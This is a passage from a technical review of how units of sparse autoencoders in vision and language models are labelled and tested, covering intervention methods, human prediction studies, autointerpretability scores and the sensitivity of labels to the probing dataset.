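A rebuilt image is evidence about a unit only if the decoder renders the change that the edit made. Gu and colleagues checked this by feeding the rebuilt images back through the encoder and the SAE. The edited unit's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. It moved steadily with the strength of the edit in 63.1 percent of cases, and the average rank correlation between strength and response was 0.71. An edit that left the activation unchanged counted as a failure, so some of the failures may have had no effect rather than the opposite effect.

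This check does not identify which component failed. The decoder might have left out the change, the encoder might have missed it in the new picture, or the SAE might have divided it among other units. In each case the viewer could draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if the decoder omits the change, a meaningful unit appears to do nothing.

The decoder could also make changes beyond the intended edit. It was trained on natural images, in which the same properties occur together. If the edit is meant to make a tail whiter, the decoder might also draw the spread feathers that usually accompany a white tail. The reconstruction would then mix the two properties again, which the intervention was supposed to prevent. Gu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. Discarding every picture that fails to change the unit's activation as intended would remove some bad evidence, but it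 would not catch pictures in which a second property changes along with the right one.

Their experiments with CLS units, which respond to the image as a whole, show that a unit's activation inside the network can differ widely from its activation in the rebuilt image. The decoder uses only patch vectors, so they had to raise a CLS unit indirectly, by editing patches that influence it. The simplest way is to push each patch along the gradient $\mathbf{g}_p$, the direction in which the CLS unit's activation rises fastest. On NABirds, a weak push raised the target activation by 180.9 inside the network, but by only 28.7 after decoding and re-encoding. A push three times as strong raised it by 342.5 inside the network but lowered it by 18.5 in the rebuilt image.

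Their alternative is to build the push from patch units that are already active in the image. They score each patch unit $k$ by how active it is and how strongly its direction affects the target, summed over the selected patches:

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| f_k(\mathbf{x}_p)\,(\mathbf{g}_p \cdot \mathbf{d}_k) \right|$$

For example, a patch unit with an activation of 10 and a sensitivity ($\mathbf{g}_p \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$) of 0.2 on a single patch scores 2. A unit with an activation of 0 and a sensitivity of 0.9 scores 0, because the image does not contain what the unit represents. The activation term makes a large difference. When Gu and colleagues ranked patch units by sensitivity alone, 96 percent of the top 128 were inactive in the selected patches.

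Combining the directions of the highest-scoring units gave a much more reliable edit. The CLS unit moved as intended 87.0 percent of the time, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The stronger push, built from 256 patch units, raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network but by only 33.9 after the round trip through the picture, so about two thirds of the effect was still lost. The benchmark tested only patch units, which moved as intended 64.4 percent of the time, and some of its gains may be small more because the pictures were drawn poorly than because intervening is a weak approach.

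### Watching a prediction change

The developers of the saev software test labels without rebuilding an image. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 units on CLIP and a simple classifier that identifies the species in a photograph from CLIP's output with 79.9 percent accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected patches on the wing and found a unit whose top examples suggested "blue feathers". When they suppressed this unit, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a unit for a dark necklace pattern changed another prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

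A similar test used DINOv2 and a classifier that labels every patch of a scene. After a unit for sand was suppressed across the whole image, the classifier labelled the sandy patches as earth or water but kept its labels for the other patches. This helps to show that the edit was specific.

This is a better test than looking at a row of images because a researcher can state such a prediction in advance and be wrong. But more than one label can pass it. A Clark's nutcracker also lacks the blue jay's crest and the black bars on its wings, so a unit for barred wings could produce the same change of species. Gu and colleagues raise this objection to prediction-based tests in general, which is why they decode the edit into a picture. The bird and scene examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often labels pass or fail.

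### Asking a language model what it sees

To label a unit, Ferrando and colleagues give a vision-language model a blank white picture, add a multiple of the unit's decoder direction to every patch vector in the image encoder, and prompt the language model to describe the highlighted element. This takes one model run per unit and requires no collection of images. The label reflects the direction's effect on the language model's output, which top examples do not show.

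On the test with generated images, where 0.5 is chance, labels from steering scored 0.675 for Gemma 3, and labels from top images with heat maps scored 0.791. Labels made by steering the unit while also showing the model the top images scored highest, at 0.838. The order was the same for InternVL3-14B (0.655, 0.775 and 0.833).

Labels from steering carry some information about the particular unit. On a sample of 1,000 units, they scored 0.691, while labels from random directions of the same length scored 0.439. But the language model can also invent things. When shown the blank picture without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly reported a white space. Larger models still gave better labels when a unit was steered.

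The test itself has trouble with properties that occur together. For one unit, steering produced a label about dense, thin branches with berries, while the top images produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Pictures generated from the second label also contain branches, so they could strongly activate a branch unit even though the label is wrong. The combined method's high score is therefore weak evidence that it avoids this mistake. In the earlier sample of 300 units, adding steering lowered InternVL3-14B's count of animal labels only from 125 to 117 with heat maps, and from 19 to 13 with masks.

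### Changing the image instead of the unit

All of these methods involve changing the unit and observing the effects. To learn what makes a unit fire, researchers have to change the input instead, for example by hiding parts of an image or comparing images that differ in one attribute.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used pixel attribution to trace a unit's activation to the patches that caused it. One CLIP unit, which they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. The cause was some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, which a crop of the strongest patch would have missed. The unit fired only when pills and a frowning face appeared together.

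To check the method, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and put patches back one at a time, beginning with those the method ranked highest. The unit's activation recovered faster than when they began with the patches where the unit was most active. The advantage was modest for units that fire on the object they respond to. They also inspected the first 100 units in each layer by hand. Units that fired away from their cause were rare in early layers but made up about 14 percent of those inspected in layer 22, near the end of the network. The count depends on their judgement of what looks inconsistent, but it suggests that a heat map of a late layer can point to the wrong place for a sizeable minority of units.

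### When firing and effect need different labels

A label based on when a unit fires can be wrong about how the unit affects the output, because these are different facts and one label may not describe both. This is an objection to replacing top examples with interventions on the unit, since a label based on effects can be just as wrong about when the unit fires.

Language models provide the clearest cases. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires on text about business and competition, and makes words about war more likely. Neither "business" nor "war" is enough as a label, but together they fit phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

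One study compared labels from top examples with two kinds of label based on the words a unit promotes. Labels from top examples were usually better at predicting what activates a unit. To test how well labels described a unit's effects, the study had a language model use each label to pick which of three texts was produced by amplifying the unit. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 dictionaries, the model picked correctly 49.2 percent of the time with labels from top examples, and 54.9 and 56.5 percent with the two kinds based on promoted words. Giving the labeller both kinds of evidence generally produced the best results on both tests.

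How often the two facts differ depends on how strictly one compares them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined 215 units of Gemma 2 2B for which they had well-supported descriptions of both what activates the unit and what it promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of these units, but most of the differing pairs were closely related. For example, one unit responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and many readers would accept "tourism" as a label for both. Some difference between what a language model has read and what it promotes is expected, because the model predicts the next word. Liu and colleagues found no connection in only 7 percent of units, including one that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

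Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish more sharply between "input features", which detect something in the text, and "output features", which drive what the model writes. A unit for the word "primary" scored high as an input feature, but amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Few units scored high on both measures, and early layers had mostly input features. Their definition may exaggerate the split, because a unit counts as an input feature only if the words that activate it match the words that its direction promotes. The war unit could therefore have a clear trigger and still score low as an input feature.

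For image models, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 CLIP units for interpretability and steerability. A unit was interpretable if its activations matched a concept from a fixed list, and steerable if raising its activation on a blank picture made a vision-language model answer with a word close to that concept. They split the units at the average of each score.

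| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.03% | 36.26% |

About 49 percent of the more interpretable units were also more steerable, compared with 41 percent of the less interpretable ones. A clear match between a unit's activations and a concept is therefore only weak evidence that changing the unit will have the matching effect. The measures may partly explain the weak link, because a one-word answer cannot express a texture or a position well, and a wrong concept from the list would lower both scores.

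The distinction also affects how to read the benchmark of Gu and colleagues, which predicts when a unit fires using evidence about what its direction adds to a picture. The gains on birds and cars suggest that what the direction adds at least partly matches what makes the unit fire, for those units. A test of how an edit changes a species prediction might show a larger benefit from interventions and a smaller one from bottom examples.

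## Whether viewers read the right concept from the images

Even a label that only describes when a unit fires can be wrong, because a viewer may pick the wrong property from the top examples. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a viewer might settle on beaks, claws or the greenery in the background. A viewer who has found the right property should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Most human tests of this ability used ordinary units in image classifiers, and the only test of sparse units was very small.

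### Choosing between two new photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units from many layers of Inception v1. They treated each channel as a unit and averaged its activation over the image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

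The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images, which a program had generated to activate the unit as much as possible, and close to chance without any reference images. These results are a good argument for using photographs, even though researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit responds to.

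A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference images. Participants were 73 percent accurate with a single strongly activating photograph and 91 percent accurate with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Adding more strong images or some weak ones tended to help, so accuracy with only a row of top examples, which is what many labellers get, probably falls between these figures. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't.

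Participants never had to name a concept, and could have matched the new photographs to the references by general resemblance. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right image. The 92 percent accuracy therefore shows that top images contain useful information, but not that viewers could have written a correct label.

### Why two extreme images are easy to tell apart

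Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from the extremes on purpose, to measure the best performance people could reach. The drawback is that a viewer with the wrong concept can also do very well. Suppose a viewer has settled on a property whose correlation with the unit's activation is $\rho$, and that both follow a normal distribution across the dataset. The two photographs have activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with $z_1$ the higher. If the viewer picks the photograph with more of the wrong property, the chance of being right is:

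$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\rho\,(z_1 - z_2)}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for two correlations. A viewer with the right concept would score 100 percent in every row.

| Photographs compared | Accuracy, ρ = 0.3 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200th highest and 200th lowest of 1.28 million | 95% | over 99% |
| 99th and 1st percentile | 85% | 97% |
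| 95th and 5th percentile | 77% | 91% |
| 85th and 15th percentile | 68% | 80% |

The wrong concept lowers the viewer's score by at most 5 points with extreme photographs, but by 20 or 32 points with the pair in the last row.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel first ran the easy version of the task on 767 units from nine image models, and collected more than 130,000 responses over the whole study. People were right about 80 percent of the time with photographs as references, and no newer or larger model was easier to interpret than Inception v1. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by drawing the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile while keeping the reference images at the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and fell further as the test photographs became less extreme.

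This decline could occur because viewers picked a property that only correlates with the right concept, or because the units respond to something else at moderate activations, as the snow neuron did with dog-like animals. Zimmermann and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely, because the activations they plotted form one smooth peak with no separate group of strong ones. But activations for several concepts can also form one smooth peak, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

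A unit's score on the easy task was also a poor predictor of how much its score fell on the harder tasks, so a researcher can't use the easy task to find units whose labels will remain reliable on the harder ones.

The same study offers evidence on whether sparser units are easier to read. For each unit, the researchers measured the share of positions where it was inactive and the share of images on which it was inactive everywhere. Neither measure was meaningfully related to how well people did. But these were ordinary units, and probably few were as selective as a unit that fires on one image in a thousand.

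For a sparse unit, the equivalent of an extreme pair is a top-activating image and a random image, which will almost never activate the unit. The similar-looking pairs in Gu and colleagues' benchmark are much harder. A language model that had seen a unit's top examples got only 61 to 75 percent of these pairs right.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation range usually differ in many ways, so people can choose between them without knowing which part of the image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could tell which part matters by showing them two copies of the same photograph. They covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square, placed where it lowered the unit's activation most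 in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more.

The researchers tested five groups of 50 crowd workers. Four groups saw nine reference images of one kind or another, and the fifth saw none. Accuracy was 66 to 67 percent with reference images and 60 percent without them. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63 percent. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

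*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a measure that makes the two experiments easier to compare:

$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Top photographs had a utility of roughly 40 points in Borowski and colleagues' task and 6 or 7 points in this one. Both studies used Inception v1 and nine strong reference images, although the earlier one also showed nine weak ones. The gap suggests that viewers can tell fairly well from top images what kind of picture activates a unit, but much less well which part of the picture is responsible.

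Marking the relevant part of each reference image didn't solve this. One group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important square patch, similar to the masks some researchers now use with sparse units, and did no better than the other groups. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape, so some were probably too large or too small for the relevant detail, and the task may understate what people had understood.

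### Testing labels with the autointerpretability score

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, contains the most direct test for sparse units in image models. It adapts the autointerpretability score (AIS), first developed for language models. The score measures how well a model can predict a unit's activations from its label.

The labelling method first finds the ten images with the highest mean activation for a unit. It divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares. A language model from the Gemma family is then given the captions for five of the images and the unit's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, but not the images themselves. From these it writes one sentence about what the unit responds to.

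The same Gemma model then acts as a simulator. It receives the label and the captions for ten other images, consisting of the remaining five top images and five random ones, and predicts the activation in all 160 squares. With $a_j$ for the true activation in square $j$, $\hat a_j$ for the prediction, and bars for averages, the score is the correlation between the two:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(\hat a_j - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\hat a_j - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

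Because the AIS is a correlation, the simulator only has to get the relative differences between activations right, not their overall scale. If the true activations are 6, 3, 0 and 0 and the predictions are 9, 5, 1 and 1, the AIS is a perfect 1.

A published example shows that a label can leave something out and still score well. Gemma labelled one unit as responding to green vegetation, and the label's AIS was 0.76. Among the captions Gemma had read, a leaf had an activation of 6 and a grassy field had 5, but a patch of blue and white sky also had 6, which the label doesn't explain. Two patches of feathers had only 3. "Outdoor background" would fit these five patches better, although a patch of water in the test images had an activation of only 2. The right label is hard to tell from so few patches.

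A simulator can also score well by recognising which images are the top ones. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 in half the squares of the five top images and 0 everywhere else. A simulator that predicted the same positive value for every square in the top images, and 0 for every other square, would have an AIS of 0.58, even though its predictions would not distinguish the squares where the unit fires from the others in those images. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in language models. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for every word in it gave an average score of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's word-by-word simulations, which used the labels.

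To check whether the captions mattered, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them at random. For one dictionary, this lowered the average AIS from 0.354 to −0.014, so the scores depend on what the captions contain. Shuffling the labels among the units would instead test whether a unit's own label predicts its activations better than another unit's label does. Chen ran this control for language-model units. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the scores there did depend on the particular label.

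### A survey of people on two sparse units

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do both tasks. They chose two units from a dictionary trained on bird photographs, one for branches and one for bodies of water. Participants saw five top images with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high, and described the concept. They then predicted the activation in every square of ten new images per unit, half of them top images and half random. Unlike Gemma, which was given captions, the participants saw only the images.

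The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16, excluding those whose descriptions of both units were missing or very vague. This is a reasonable way to filter out careless answers. But if some of the five excluded people looked carefully at the top images and couldn't say what they had in common, the method failed for them, and the survey overstates how well viewers do.

Most of the remaining participants named branches and water, as Gemma had, but found it harder to predict the activations. Their average AIS was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Scores for water varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.31. One participant wrote that they couldn't tell two of the levels apart. So people can name the right concept from the top images and still be unsure how strongly the unit will respond to a given patch.

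Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated an AIS for each image. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's across 14 images, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. They left out another six images because the unit did not activate on any of the 16 squares, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. Gemma correctly predicted no activation for four of these images, and seven of the 16 participants did so for all or nearly all six.

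The correlation shows that Gemma and people tended to do well on the same images, which is some reason to think the AIS tracks what people can read from a unit's images. But the interval is so wide that the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The survey also covered only two units, both easy to name, so it can't show how people would do on a typical one. Gemma and the participants each used their own descriptions, so nobody tested whether a person could make good predictions from Gemma's label.

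### Scores for whole dictionaries

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the AIS for three kinds of SAE, each trained on patches from every pairing of three image encoders with three image collections. For each of the 27 combinations, they scored the 200 units with the highest average activation, out of 12,288. The table gives the average for each kind of SAE over its nine combinations.

| Kind of SAE | Share of units active on a patch | Average AIS | Range of AIS |
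|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | about 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Top-K, which keeps only the strongest activations | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which selects units one at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Only the matching-pursuit dictionaries are sparse enough for ten top images to cover much of what activates a unit. They also have the highest average AIS, which fits the argument that sparse units are easier to label, but the top-K dictionaries score lower than the much denser standard ones. Even 0.35 is modest for a test that includes top images and random ones. All 27 dictionaries reconstructed the activation vectors well, capturing at least 89 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good labels.

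Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the AIS with the monosemanticity score (MS), which measures how alike the images that activate a unit are. The two scores don't rise together, which they should if similar images make a concept easy to read. Across the 27 combinations, the averages in their results have a correlation of about −0.33, which could easily be due to chance. Neither score correlated strongly with the standard measures of a dictionary, including reconstruction quality, sparsity, how similar the two closest directions are, how far the directions lie from real patch vectors, and how many pairs of units ever fire on the same image.

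They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that units are interpretable. That is reasonable, but the lack of correlation between AIS and MS is weaker evidence than it appears. They print the version of MS that divides by the total number of image pairs, which gives rarely active units scores near zero. They seem to have used this version, since the matching-pursuit dictionaries have the lowest average MS for every encoder and collection, with one average of only 0.0004. If so, MS would mostly measure how often a unit fires.

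The comparison is also between whole dictionaries, so within one dictionary, units with similar top images could still get better labels than units with mixed ones. Testing this would require both scores for the same units, with MS computed as a weighted average.

### What gets lost between the images and the phrase

The AIS procedure captions the images, then produces a label from the captions. A caption that describes "a mix of gray, brown and white" feathers may leave out the detail that activates the unit, and the labeller can't recover it. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in Gemma's labels were rather generic. For the same dictionary, the average AIS ranged from 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.35 with a larger one, so a low score may reflect a weak captioner or labeller as much as an unclear unit.

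Most methods for labelling image units give a vision-language model the images themselves rather than captions, often in a grid with activation strengths. This keeps the visual detail until the last step, when the model has to reduce nine or ten pictures to a phrase. A phrase such as "white and brown dogs" doesn't convey whether the unit would respond to a white cat, or how much less it would respond to a dog that is only partly brown. In Gu and colleagues' benchmark, text labels gave lower accuracy than the top examples they were based on in all eight settings, by 3.2 points on average.

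A labeller can also describe what is typical of an object instead of what the images show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, answered "4 legs" 99.43 percent of the time when shown pictures of five-legged animals. A simple classifier trained on the output of its vision encoder could count the legs correctly in 95 percent of animal pictures, so the information had reached the language model, which still gave the usual answer. A unit that responds to something unusual in familiar objects could easily get a label that names only the objects.

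The same study found that vision-language models are biased towards the overall pattern in a grid. If that also applies to grids of photographs, a labeller shown seven dogs and two carpets may well write "dogs" and ignore the carpets.

Automatically testing and revising a label doesn't necessarily correct this. *LINE* (2026) describes a method in which a language model improves a neuron's label over several rounds, but warns that with a polysemantic neuron, the method may keep improving the score for one of the neuron's meanings and never explore the others.

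### When the labeller is also the judge

Automatic labels need checking, and using the same model to check them is convenient. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each unit from its top images, then judge whether the labels of the units active on a new image fitted that image. They instructed it in the prompt to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image.

Using the labelling model as the judge can inflate the score because it is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of labels are wrong. An independent judge that accepts every correct label and rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones would accept 76 percent of all labels. If the labelling model also accepts every correct label but rejects only 40 percent of the wrong ones, it would accept 88 percent. The acceptance rate rises further if the judge is told to reject only clear mismatches, or if the labels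 are so vague that they fit almost anything.

Karmacharya and colleagues mainly used the judge to compare two sets of images, and found that labels fitted ordinary ImageNet images more often than images unlike the training data. A lenient judge is less of a problem for this comparison, because it is lenient with both sets of images. The absolute level of agreement is harder to interpret, since they did not check the judge against human judgments.

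The AIS compares simulated activations with real ones, so a simulator that accepts a wrong label does not raise the score. But using one model for both labelling and simulation could still raise it if the simulator links a vague label to the concept the labeller used it for and a person would not.

People can also judge labels too generously if the test is too easy. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common test, in which raters see a unit's top images and decide whether the label fits them. The score is the share of images that the label fits. In a collection of bird photographs, the label "bird" would score 100 percent for every unit.

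Even a test with both active and inactive examples can give away the answers. Chen examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website about the units of language models. Each test shows a passage with some words marked, and a model decides whether the marked words fit the label. The passages on which the unit was silent had more marked words on average (3.6, compared with 1.9). A rule that only counted the marks, and was told how many the silent passages had, was right 96.9 percent of the time, while the language models that had read the labels were right 83.8 percent of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to active and silent passages.)

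Chen did not find that the language models used this shortcut, or that published rankings of units were wrong. But the result does show that a high score alone is not evidence for a label. The score needs to be compared with what someone could get without reading the label.

### Human tests on many sparse units

The dispute is hard to settle with the existing evidence because the large human experiments used ordinary units and the one on sparse units covered only two of them. No published study appears to have tested whether people can predict the responses of a large random sample of sparse units. The 71 people who compared grids of images to check the monosemanticity score only had to judge which grid's images looked more alike.

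A better test would draw units at random from a sparse dictionary, including units whose top images look confusing. People would describe what they see in the top images, then choose which of two new, similar-looking images activates the unit more strongly. Some pairs should include moderate activations, since a viewer with the wrong concept can do well on extreme ones. Other participants would get only the written description, which would separate mistakes in reading the images from information lost in the wording. Two control groups, one with no explanation and one with a label from another unit, would show how much of the accuracy comes from guessing or from general knowledge of the dataset.

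This need not be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated that about 84 units, with 30 responses each, are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two models. That took 63 participants per condition at $2.79 each, or about $176 before fees and the cost of rejected answers. For tests that cover a unit's whole range of activation, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the labelling needed about 30-fold by choosing the most informative images to show raters. With this and other savings, a comparison of five labelling methods for ordinary vision neurons cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. Linear explanations, which use several weighted concepts, did much better than the other methods. A similar comparison on sparse units would show whether a single phrase is enough to describe them.

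## Whether the label depends on the images searched

A viewer can only name what the probing dataset contains, even if they interpret the top images perfectly. If a unit responds to trumpets and drainpipes, and the dataset has no drainpipes, the top images will all show trumpets. The same unit might get a different label with another dataset, and each label would look convincing beside its own top images. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, lists the limited diversity of examples as a weakness of all dataset-based methods. Researchers still need to find out how often labels change in practice, and whether a label that holds for only one dataset is a mistake.

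### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known demonstration comes from language models and predates sparse units. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the neurons of BERT, a 2018 model that turns text into vectors. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four datasets: questions from the website Quora, a question-answering collection, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten.

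A neuron often seemed to represent a single, simple concept within one dataset but could seem to represent something else in another. Annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Linear combinations of neurons were misleading in the same way, which matters for sparse units because each of them also corresponds to a direction in activation space.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so different datasets fill different parts of BERT's activation space. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, annotators sometimes see a pattern that isn't there. A few outlying sentences also appeared among the top examples of many different neurons, so the same sentence could support several unrelated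 labels.

Sparse units may be less prone to this illusion. Some sentence always ranks first for a dense neuron, even if nothing in the dataset is a good match. A sparse unit should be inactive or only weakly active when its concept is missing, so a labeller who sees the activations as well as the examples would have reason to doubt the examples.

### Two datasets for one image classifier

For image models, the clearest comparison also uses ordinary neurons. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene-classification network, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Network Dissection matches a neuron's strongest activations to image regions that people have labelled.

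About half of the neurons (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix) received very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "washer" in ADE20k and "bicycle" in Pascal, another "tent" and "bus", and neuron 239 "pool table" and "horse". Pool tables and horses both have a broad body on four legs, so a neuron that responded to this shape could get both labels, but the researchers did not test this.

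Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the explanation that the neurons are polysemantic, because only seven of the 69 neurons in the appendix passed Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04 for both of their labels. Their check could miss some polysemantic neurons, because the score also depends on how common a concept is. The score is the overlap between the neuron's marked area and the concept's area, divided by their union, and the neuron's marked area is always about 0.5 percent of the total. A concept that covers only 0.01 percent therefore can't score above 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, even if the neuron responds to every instance. Concept frequencies differ greatly between the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

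The two datasets also have different lists of labelled concepts, so some neurons may have changed labels only because the better word was missing from one list. This part of the result applies less to sparse units, whose labels rarely come from a fixed list.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probing dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7 percent of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal, so neither dataset closely resembled the training images.

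### Resampling a single dataset

Labels can change even when the images come from the same source. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resampled a probing dataset 100 times and relabelled each neuron each time. They drew images from the original dataset at random with replacement until the new one was the same size, so each new dataset left out about 37 percent of the original images and repeated others. The table shows how often a neuron received its most common label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90 percent of the runs.

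| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.1) | 51.2% (5.9) | 53.7% (5.6) |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% (2.1) | 91.3% (1.3) | 27.8% (7.0) |

Some of these changes probably replace a label with a near-synonym, which would make the labels look less stable than they are. Anyone comparing labels from two datasets still needs this baseline, because some of the disagreement would occur even between two samples of one dataset.

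Rare concepts are the hardest to match reliably. One way to score a label is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. If a share $\rho$ of the $N$ images contains the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score is within this distance of the true one:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.01 for a concept in half the images and 0.19 for a concept in one image in 1,000. Many sparse units respond to concepts at least that rare.

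A larger dataset shrinks the margin, but the guarantee depends on the images being a random sample of those the researcher cares about. If the source is skewed, adding more images from it makes the label more stable without correcting the skew.

### A stripe unit in a collection full of zebras

Suppose a unit responds to stripes of any kind, and a researcher searches 50,000 photographs from African wildlife reserves. The collection has 500 photographs of zebras and five of other striped things, such as tents and tourists' shirts. Even if the unit responds just as strongly to the tents and shirts, there is about a 90 percent chance that the top ten images are all zebras. The researcher names the unit "zebra", and a test on other photographs from the same reserves will support the name.

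The way to expose the mistake is to add images on which the two labels make different predictions.

| Added image | Activation if the unit responds to stripes | Activation if it responds to zebras |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary zebra | high | high |
| Plain brown horse | low | low |
| Striped shirt or awning | high | low |
| Tiger | high | low |
| Zebra in silhouette, with no stripes visible | low | high |

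The horse doesn't help in choosing between the labels, because both predict a low activation for it. This limits methods that show the labeller similar images with weak activations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that such images improve neuron labels, and here they would draw attention to the striped coat. But in this collection they would mostly be horses and antelopes, so "zebra" would still fit.

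Adding 500 photographs of striped clothes, awnings and road crossings lowers the chance of ten zebras in a row to about 0.1 percent. If the tiger activates the unit and the shirt doesn't, the right label may be "striped animals" rather than either of the original labels.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches sparse units to the objects that people labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The four images that most activate the unit matched to "sports ball" all show tennis. The paper concludes that the unit does not separate the ball from its setting. Photographs of footballs, and of tennis courts without a ball, would help show which of the two activates it.

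### Sparse units searched in several datasets

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have labelled a large sample of sparse image units twice, using a different dataset each time, and compared the labels. Several studies have come close.

Lim and colleagues searched for the top images of PatchSAE units in ImageNet and in four smaller collections of flowers, pets, food and assorted objects (Caltech101). The top images for a Christmas unit showed Christmas objects or styles in every collection. A unit for hockey and skating had low average activations on flowers and pets, and its top images there had no clear connection with either sport. Its average was higher in the food collection, where the top images included a hockey game in the background and a game character on roller skates. This supports the idea that a labeller can treat a sparse unit's weak activations as a sign that the collection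 lacks its concept. But the published comparison shows only a few units, and the researchers knew what each was supposed to represent before they looked at the other collections.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) avoid depending on a probing dataset by matching each unit directly to one of 20,000 common English words. They checked the names against top images from four datasets not used to train the dictionary. The top images for units named "striped" and "asleep" fit those names in all four datasets, and the sleeping subjects belonged to different species. However, they chose these examples from units whose directions closely matched a word. In their user study, units with a poor match had less consistent top images. A list of single words can also be too coarse. For example, two units for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridge".

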